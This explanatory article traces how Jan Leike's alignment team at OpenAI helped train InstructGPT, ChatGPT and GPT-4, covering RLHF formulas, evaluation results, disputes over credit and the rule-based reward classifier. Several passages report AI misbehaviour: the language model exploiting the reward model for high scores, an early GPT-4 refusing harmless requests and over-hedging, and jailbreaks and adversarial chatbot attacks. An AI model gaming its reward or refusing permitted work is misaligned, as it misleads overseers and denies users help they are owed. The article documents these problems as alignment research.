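# Jan Leike's alignment team and the making of ChatGPT and GPT-4

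## The alignment team and InstructGPT

Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, led the alignment team at OpenAI when the company released InstructGPT (January 2022), ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). He earned a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory at the Australian National University and then worked at DeepMind, where he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce outputs people prefer. With five others, he wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. At the start of 2021 he took over a team at OpenAI that was already applying RLHF to language models.

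Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Leike's team worked on it using OpenAI's existing models, hoping to find methods that would also work on far more capable ones. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), defends this choice by arguing that real systems quickly show which techniques work, but it acknowledges that problems specific to superhuman systems do not come up.

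The team worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI sold through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* for Fortune magazine, Jeremy Kahn (2022) reported Leike's example of the trouble this caused. If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well respond with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since a document that contains one such request could easily be a list of them, but it is useless to the person who asked.

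To measure progress, Ouyang and colleagues needed a more definite standard than "what people intend", so they borrowed a three-part one from earlier work. A model should be helpful (it helps the user solve their task), honest (it does not fabricate or mislead) and harmless (it does no physical, psychological or social harm). Honesty was hard to measure because nobody could determine what the model "believed" and compare it with what it wrote. They instead measured whether its statements were true, and said that this captures only a small part of honesty.

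### How the training worked

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to supply the human judgement. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely wrote plain instructions. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story about a bear at the beach. More than 96% of the data was in English.

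The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers written by people. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts.

For the second step contractors ranked answers that the models had produced. They saw between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs at once, so the data accumulates quickly. The researchers used it to train a reward model, a separate network with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. For each pair of answers, the loss that its training tries to make small is

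$$
L = -\log \sigma\,(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{other}}), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}
$$

Here $s_{\text{preferred}}$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, $s_{\text{other}}$ is the score of the other answer in the pair, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores therefore determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The full loss is the average of $L$ over all pairs in a ranking and over all prompts.

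Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer the contractor preferred and 0.2 to the other. The logistic function turns the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first answer, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability assigned to the contractor's choice would be only 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss over all the pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers set the zero point so that the answers the contractors wrote themselves scored zero on average.

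In the third step no person looks at the answers. The fine-tuned model receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weak point is the reward model, which only approximates what people like. Push hard enough against it and the language model will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step, which turns the raw score $s$ of an answer into a reduced reward $R$:

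$$
R = s - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})}
$$

The fraction compares how likely the model in training ($p_{\text{new}}$) and the fine-tuned model it started from ($p_{\text{old}}$) are to write that answer to the same prompt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 2.0 but the new model has become 20 times likelier than the old one to write it, the logarithm is about 3; with $\beta$ at 0.1 (again an invented figure) the penalty is 0.3, and 1.7 of the reward is left. What training maximises is the average of $R$ plus one further term:

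$$
\text{objective} = \text{average}(R) + \gamma \cdot \text{average}\big(\log p_{\text{new}}(\text{passage})\big)
$$

The passages come from GPT-3's original training data, so the last term, with its weight $\gamma$, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text.

This sequence became the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). By the survey's account, reinforcement learning on a much larger scale became central in 2025, and recipes had split into many specialist models by 2026.

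### What it achieved

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the main test, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. GPT-3 does better when the prompt opens with a few worked examples, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3 was given them. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size, and this result drew the most notice.

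The prompts for this test came from people using an InstructGPT model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got much the same result. The judges had also produced the training data, so they might have been rewarding their own taste. But a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the data and had taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This answers the concern that the model had overfitted to particular people, but it doesn't show what a wider public would have preferred, because the second group came from the same two hiring firms as the first.

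InstructGPT made things up, or hallucinated, 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text. This is the paper's clearest evidence on hallucination. Results were more mixed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often overall, but its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

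InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it was no less toxic without that request. It did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

The training also made the model worse at some things it had been able to do before, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. After plain PPO, scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French. If alignment makes a model less capable, developers have a reason to skip it. The last term of the formula above addresses this by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. It reduced the declines on every test and left the model better than GPT-3 at sentence completion, though still worse on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation. Increasing the drift penalty,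 a simpler fix, did not work as well.

Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Such a small addition is unlikely to have taught the model much that was new. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's launch announcement, which Leike wrote with his colleague Ryan Lowe, likewise describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Leike later cited InstructGPT as a reason for optimism about alignment.

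### What it left unsolved

Ouyang and colleagues describe their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". For example, when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that the model hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one does not know, which led the contractors to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn to score them highly.

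Obedience was a more serious problem, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest it may be the models' greatest limitation. In most cases InstructGPT did what the user asked even where that could cause harm, and when prompted to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. This was because contractors preparing the training data put helpfulness first when it conflicted with harmlessness. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues left it to later work to train models to refuse harmful requests. Leike told Kahn that someone could easily turn such a compliant system towards racism or sexism, and that it "will still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic".

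The intentions the model follows came from contractors, researchers and customers. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons the researchers paid for only one opinion. The researchers also wrote the labeling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned a model to one particular group of people for one application, and they say that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once.

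### Who did the work

The InstructGPT paper lists 20 authors. In a footnote, it identifies nine of them, including Leike and Lowe, as primary authors and describes the work as "a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team", with Leike and Lowe as team leads. Lowe is the corresponding author. The team's credit is well established, but Leike's own share is harder to determine, partly because OpenAI had put a first version of InstructGPT on its API in January 2021, about when he arrived.

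Much of the groundwork was older. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that Geoffrey Irving built up a team at OpenAI in 2018 to fine-tune language models, and that it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano ran the team after Irving left for DeepMind, and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Lowe came to lead this effort, which, in Christiano's words, "spun out into a different team". Leike took over the original team when Christiano left. This differs slightly from the footnote, which lists Lowe and Leike as joint leaders of one team. Perhaps the Alignment team of early 2022 was two groups under one name, with Lowe's closer to the product. On either account, Leike was a leader of the project but did not originate it, although he had contributed to the method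 through the 2017 paper.

### "The first ever RLHF LLM"

When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had "launched the first ever RLHF LLM" (large language model) with InstructGPT. InstructGPT was not the first language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI researchers had used the method to train models to summarize text in 2019 and 2020, and Leike co-authored a 2021 paper that did the same for whole books. Ouyang and colleagues present their work as an application of an existing method to a much broader range of tasks. Leike's claim can only be right about the launch, and at first sight it is, because OpenAI announced InstructGPT as the first use of its alignment research in its product and made the new models the default for API customers.

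But the models that customers received were not the ones in the paper. A footnote to the announcement discloses that the versions on the API came from a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe later. The description arrived in the autumn of 2022, in a page of documentation called "Model index for researchers". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces its entries for two of the models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Together with what the paper discloses about the earliest version, they give this picture:

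| Model on the API | How OpenAI trained it |
|---|---|
| First InstructGPT version, January 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on people's example answers |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on people's example answers and on model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003, late November 2022 | PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons |

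OpenAI called the method in the middle row FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It uses human feedback but no reward model or reinforcement learning. Going by OpenAI's documentation, then, the default InstructGPT models of January 2022 were not RLHF models in the paper's sense. The first in the series that was, text-davinci-003, came out in the same week as ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained by much the same method. Scale, which had supplied some of the contractors, made the same distinction at the time in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, calling text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model in contrast to its predecessor.

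Leike's claim has a partial defence. When a reader asked him where the highly rated answers used in FeedME came from, he replied that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. If some of those were PPO models, the models customers used had learned indirectly from RLHF. In his reply, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes it, he does not say whether any of them were PPO models.

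That post, on the forum LessWrong, is a correction. Its author had spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF caused the odd habits of text-davinci-002, and nobody had pointed out the mistake. A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceit. A commenter there gave what seems a more accurate account, that OpenAI never stated that the two were the same model, but that it was easy to come away thinking so, and that the company did little to correct the impression, though individual researchers did. The announcement explains RLHF at length in its main text, then immediately says that the resulting models are now the default, and mentions the difference only in a footnote.

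It is uncertain how much customers missed by getting the supervised version. In the paper's tests, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the model from the first step alone about 73% of the time, which suggests that the later steps were worthwhile. But FeedME improved on that first step, so the gap between FeedME and the full InstructGPT was probably smaller. Christiano, who had seen text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 compared side by side, judged the difference real but modest.

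## ChatGPT: how it was trained and who built it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) describes it as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slight differences in data collection. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning, then trained a reward model, then used PPO. It converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue and mixed it with new conversations.

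Trainers wrote the new conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. To get rankings, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and had the model write several alternatives, which trainers ranked in the context of the conversation. OpenAI repeated the process several times. It also started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, whereas the InstructGPT paper had used GPT-3.

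John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder and the inventor of PPO, explained why the switch to dialogue mattered in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task that confused both the model and the people labeling the data. People already had an intuitive sense of what a helpful chat robot should be like, he said, so the model ended up with a more coherent personality.

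OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had come in 2015 and was very excited to be there, accepting the false premise as it had with the question about eating socks. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to pretend he had come in 2015. It imagined his surprise at the skyscrapers and at learning that many people no longer see him as a hero. But OpenAI picked the example, and its post has no figures on how often ChatGPT did better. Will Douglas Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, for MIT Technology Review, quotes Schulman as saying that the models had seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than others in limited evaluations.

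### Why false answers were hard to train away

ChatGPT still wrote false answers that sounded plausible, and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. One was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model learns what trainers prefer, and a trainer who can't tell a real date from an invented one has no basis for ranking the real one higher. Another was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

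The third reason concerns supervised fine-tuning. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers write from what they know. Suppose a trainer looks up the year a small bridge opened and puts it in an example answer. If the model has never seen that fact, the example mostly teaches it to give a date confidently. If another trainer doesn't know the year and says so, a model that does know it learns to withhold it. Reinforcement learning should help, since trainers rank answers that the model itself produced, but they still need to know which answers are true.

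Schulman was fairly hopeful about reducing hallucination when he spoke to Patel. During development, he had been excited that "pretty straightforward methods" could reduce blatant cases a good deal, though not eliminate them. The instruction-following model that OpenAI had released shortly before was good at writing and poetry, but he thought the chat model was better at recognizing its own limits.

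The model was also wordy. OpenAI attributed this partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimization, which could exaggerate a mild preference like this one and which InstructGPT's drift penalty was meant to limit. ChatGPT also kept reminding users that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Leike told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put that line in, but that the raters ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought the raters had begun to reward what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you are not.

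Leike said ChatGPT should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, but OpenAI admitted at launch that the model usually guessed instead. Training it to refuse harmful requests, which the InstructGPT researchers had left to later work, was more successful, but ChatGPT still sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI added a separate filter to warn about or block some types of unsafe content.

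### Who built it

The launch post ends with a list of 87 names, without roles. Schulman is first and Leike is 49th. The eleven names after Schulman's are in alphabetical order by first name and the rest are not, which may mean that OpenAI listed a core group of twelve first. The order alone doesn't prove this, and Leike's position in the list doesn't measure his contribution.

The post's list includes nine of the 20 InstructGPT authors, among them Ryan Lowe and the paper's first author, Long Ouyang. It also includes 12 of the 14 people whom OpenAI's GPT-4 report later credited with foundational work on RLHF and InstructGPT. Most of the people behind the method were therefore connected with ChatGPT in some way, but the post doesn't distinguish those who worked on the chatbot from those whose earlier work it used.

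Schulman told Patel that he had worked on WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of web browsing. After the first version, he said, it was clear to the team that the next should be conversational, because people naturally want to ask follow-up questions. They built it on GPT-3.5 and spent most of 2022 on it. It could also browse the web, but they gave browsing less emphasis once they saw how much the model already knew.

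During this time OpenAI's "flagship RL effort" was instruction following, because its customers used instruction-following models. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first fine-tuned versions used the instruction-following methods. Schulman said these versions were unreliable but so impressive that people "forgot about chat for a little while". He called chat an "alternative branch". His group kept working on chat and eventually mixed the chat and instruction-following data, which is consistent with the launch post.

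Other accounts put Schulman in charge. Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, writes that he "led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT". The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four OpenAI employees, likewise traces the chatbot to WebGPT. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 or to narrow the chatbot to a tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it general, and he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for an early release. According to two of the employees, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, Schulman had the deciding vote.

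So Schulman's reinforcement learning group ran the project, and Leike's alignment team supplied the training method, the InstructGPT data and some of the people. The two groups' work overlapped. WebGPT was partly alignment research, because Jacob Hilton, who led it, wanted to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, meaning ways to help people judge AI work that is too difficult for them to judge unaided. Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) counts both WebGPT and InstructGPT as alignment research. It also says that one team worked on making OpenAI's current products as aligned as possible, another worked on aligning future models beyond human supervision, and the two worked closely together. TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, lists Ouyang and four other InstructGPT authors among WebGPT's authors, but not Leike.

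Leike says on his homepage that he was "involved in the development of" ChatGPT, without saying how. The Verge credits him with "a crucial role in refining ChatGPT's conversational abilities", but it cites nobody for this and mentions it only in passing before turning to his resignation. Schulman says the conversational side was mainly his own group's work. Leike did describe to Heaven in some detail what the raters were meant to reward, so he may have helped set those standards. There is no record of how much of their time he or his team spent on the chatbot.

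### The launch and what followed

OpenAI expected little from the release. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025) that the company had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialized tools, then returned to it in November when those failed to catch on internally. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had been trying the prototype, and The Verge reports that only about a tenth of them used it every day. Most employees who guessed in an internal poll predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but ChatGPT had a million within five days.

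Before the release, everybody at OpenAI "sat down and tried to break the model", Leike told Heaven, and outside groups did the same. Agarwal said that this turned up some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced them too, so the risk seemed acceptable for a research preview. Schulman similarly said that ChatGPT should be good to go if it was better than the models already available. This standard compares only the models, not how many people would use them. Agarwal acknowledged that problems OpenAI had known about became critical once ChatGPT went viral.

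Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that many OpenAI employees who weren't directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realize ChatGPT had launched. The passage, which Willison quotes, does not name a team. It could mean the alignment team or the small trust-and-safety staff, which The Atlantic treats as separate elsewhere. Leike's description of the testing suggests that he, at least, knew the model well before the public did.

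When Heaven interviewed Leike, Schulman, Fedus and Agarwal in early 2023, Leike called ChatGPT's reception "overwhelming". He wanted to understand what was driving it, but said "honestly, we don't understand". As a partial explanation, he said the same basic models had been on OpenAI's API for almost a year, so ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. But it was "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", and he said it was conversational, easy to access and tried to help. Schulman agreed that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability, and Fedus said the conversational data had made a big difference. None of them could separate the effect of the training from the effect of a free web page that anyone could use.

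By then OpenAI had updated the model several times. In the first weeks the staff went through the worst examples that users had found and discussed how to fix each one. Many were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break the rules it was trained to follow, and OpenAI added these to its training and test data. It also had one chatbot attack another, then trained ChatGPT on the attacks that succeeded, hoping it would learn to ignore them. Leike expected this adversarial training to make jailbreaking much harder but wasn't sure it would ever stop it. He said the team had known before launch that jailbreaks were possible. But it is very hard to foresee which problems will matter once a system is in use, he said, so OpenAI was putting a lot of effort into monitoring the system and responding to problems.

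### Did alignment research speed up the race?

Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI think the alignment researchers did harm. They argue that GPT-3 was hard to sell because it was hard to control, and that RLHF solved that problem. The resulting product, they say, drew money and competitors into AI, leaving less time to make more powerful systems safe. Google treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat, according to The Verge, and Microsoft released its own chatbot, Bing Chat, in early 2023.

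Paul Christiano answered this charge in his January 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research. He had helped invent the method, so he was not a neutral judge. His main defence was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time, since training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He argued that others would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back could lead people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught up. Finally, he argued that researchers needed a basic working method before they could study its failures or build anything better.

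Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT would bring roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than GPT-3, and that the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought it mattered most that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary people and had made it easy to use. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

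Schulman's later remarks to Patel support this, up to a point. Asked whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, he said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning. But he said they would have needed more than a single round of training on human-written answers. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which "looks a bit more like RL".

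Another commenter suggested that RLHF might matter less for producing good answers than for avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a chatbot largely on how well it avoids bad answers. This is plausible, since Facebook had withdrawn its Galactica bot shortly before ChatGPT came out, after it generated false research. Habryka later took Bing Chat's erratic behaviour as a sign of what happens without RLHF. That evidence is weak, because he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and a further commenter noted that Bing Chat repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which points to poor training in general.

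Christiano also argued that Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT, or something as good, without the earlier RLHF research. Habryka objected that Schulman himself cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. A better argument for Christiano's view is that people outside OpenAI were also interested in chatbots. Google had already published two, Meena and LaMDA, although Schulman remembered them as more for fun than for practical work.

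The two men ended up closer than they began. Habryka explained that he put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These are rough intuitions that nobody can check.

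Christiano's reply rebuts the claim that reinforcement learning in particular made ChatGPT a commercial success, but it is a weaker defense of alignment research as a whole. The dialogues he thought could have replaced RLHF would still have been examples of how people wanted a model to behave, and Leike had attributed ChatGPT's appeal partly to how well it did what people wanted. The alignment team very probably helped make the chatbot sellable. Whether the world lost much time as a result depends on how soon another company would have done the same.

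## GPT-4: what the alignment training did and how it is credited

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waitlist. The base model had finished training the previous August, and OpenAI wrote on its launch page that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning" the model. Ryan Lowe gave Fortune the same figure, and Kahn (2023) described him in the magazine's article on the launch as co-leading the company's alignment team.

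OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, its training data and most of the training method, for reasons of competition and safety. It describes the safety work in more detail. OpenAI started with the method from the InstructGPT paper, and some of the feedback came from people using ChatGPT, Lowe told Kahn.

### What OpenAI added to RLHF

With RLHF alone, GPT-4 would still give advice on committing crimes, but it also refused harmless requests and hedged too much. OpenAI blamed unclear instructions to labelers about what to reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a later OpenAI experiment. When annotators ranked answers to people asking about self-harm, some favoured answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting a mistake like that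 often means paying people to label the data again.

OpenAI also added testing by outside experts. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and alignment research, to attack early versions of the model. OpenAI used their findings in training. For example, an early version gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical at home, so OpenAI collected more data on refusing such requests, and the released version declined. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on the model's risks, OpenAI acknowledges that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

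OpenAI also assembled training prompts about safety. Most came from real users, with their consent, and software and human reviewers sorted them by type of content. To show more precisely what the model should refuse, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible. A model that had only learned to avoid certain topics would refuse these too, and the training penalized those refusals.

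### A classifier that grades refusals

The third addition was the rule-based reward model. This is GPT-4 itself, working from written instructions, grading the answers of the GPT-4 in training. It takes three inputs: the user's prompt (which is optional), the answer, and a rubric written by people. In the simplified rubric that OpenAI uses to explain the method, the classifier must put each answer into one of four classes:

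- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer that contains disallowed content
- a safe answer that is not a refusal

The reward depends on the prompt as well as the class. The model earns a reward for refusing harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, and for answering prompts that OpenAI knows to be harmless. A polite refusal can therefore lower the reward on a harmless prompt, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

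The real rubric for refusals has 18 options and covers style in detail. The ideal refusal is a short apology beginning with "I" and a statement that the model can't help. It must not give reasons, mention policies or use the word "we". There are separate options for refusals that moralize or change the subject. Another rubric, for medical and legal advice, requires a disclaimer, tentative wording and a suggestion to see a professional. Its example of a suitable suggestion is "you should consult a qualified attorney", even though the rubric forbids telling people what they "should" do.

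OpenAI then had to combine this grade with the score from the ordinary reward model. Mu and colleagues give a formula for a later version of the method:

$$
\text{total score} = s + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i
$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score for the answer, each $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability that some description fits the answer (for instance, that it contains an apology), and $w_i$ is that description's weight. As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a detailed answer about bomb-making and 0.5 to a refusal, because it has learned to score helpful answers highly. Let "contains disallowed content" have a weight of −2 and "refuses" a weight of 1. If the grader gives a 95% probability that the detailed answer contains disallowed content, that answer's total falls to 0.1. If it gives a 90% probability that the other answer is a refusal, that answer's total rises to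 1.4, so the refusal now scores higher. For GPT-4, OpenAI likewise chose weights to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences, and rewrote some of the reward model's training data where the two conflicted.

One precedent for the idea, which OpenAI cites, was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose developers had also trained a model to detect broken rules. That training required more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people, according to Mu and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's classifier needed only its instructions.

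OpenAI illustrates the effect with the question "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?" An early GPT-4 refused, saying it could not help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products". The later version suggested shops with discounts, duty-free purchases at airports, online sellers and Native American reservations, where tobacco is often untaxed. It also warned about the dangers of smoking at the beginning and end of its answer. OpenAI notes that answers vary from one attempt to the next.

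Mu and colleagues' experiments with other models are better evidence of how much the classifiers contributed than a single example or OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which combine the classifiers' effect with that of everything else. Their score, out of 100, combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones. A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, one trained on safety data labeled by people scored 91.7, and one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. The human safety data lowered the score because it made the model refuse too often. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, warns that handing safety checks to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases.

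OpenAI has since moved away from training models to choose between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call that approach appropriate for GPT-4's launch but brittle. When they asked o3, a later OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, it fully answered a neutrally worded request and refused a more suspicious one. For GPT-5, they graded each answer's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two scores, so the model could earn a good reward by giving safe, general help.

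### The results

OpenAI compared the finished GPT-4 with versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT:

| What OpenAI measured | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Labelers' preference on 5,214 user prompts | Preferred to GPT-3.5 on 70.2%, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo on 61.1% |
| Answering requests for disallowed content | 82% less than GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests according to policy | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
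| Toxic output on a standard set of prompts | 0.73%, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding additions to a text it was given | 29 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 |

The 82% is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 disallowed requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9. OpenAI measured this on prompts chosen to be difficult, so it does not show how often ordinary users got harmful answers. The preference test left out prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so it measures everyday helpfulness. Its labelers did not know which model had written which answer. GPT-4's smaller lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how much the headline figure depends on which model GPT-4 is compared with.

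None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the alignment training, because GPT-4 also had a more capable base model. But the training very probably explains the improvement on disallowed requests. OpenAI found that without safeguards GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on illegal activities than earlier models, so greater capability alone would have made the problem worse. The toxicity figure is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had also filtered some erotic text out of the base model's training data.

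### What RLHF changed and what it did not

OpenAI tested the same model on exams before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. GPT-4's improvement on a simulated bar exam, from around the bottom 10% of test-takers to around the top 10%, therefore seems to come mostly from the base model. Some individual scores changed much more than the average. The score on an economics exam fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while the score on a chemistry exam rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. OpenAI also wrote on the launch page that RLHF lowers exam performance "without active effort". The alignment tax that the InstructGPT researchers had found was still there, and OpenAI had worked to offset it.

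Exam scores also understate how much RLHF helped users. OpenAI wrote that the base model needed carefully written prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions". The researchers gave it worked examples in the exam test, which most users would not do.

Truthfulness improved much more. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common falsehoods, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it scored far higher. OpenAI reports accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. It had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions, which leaves some doubt about the size of the gain.

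Asked how OpenAI had reduced hallucination, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." The system card is more specific. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them, with further labeled comparisons, to train the reward model. For tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should stick to a given text, GPT-4 produced the training data itself:

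1. GPT-4 answered a prompt.
2. It listed any hallucinations in its answer.
3. It rewrote the answer without them.
4. It checked the new version, and if it found no hallucinations, OpenAI kept the two answers as a comparison for the reward model. If it did find some, the process could repeat up to five times.

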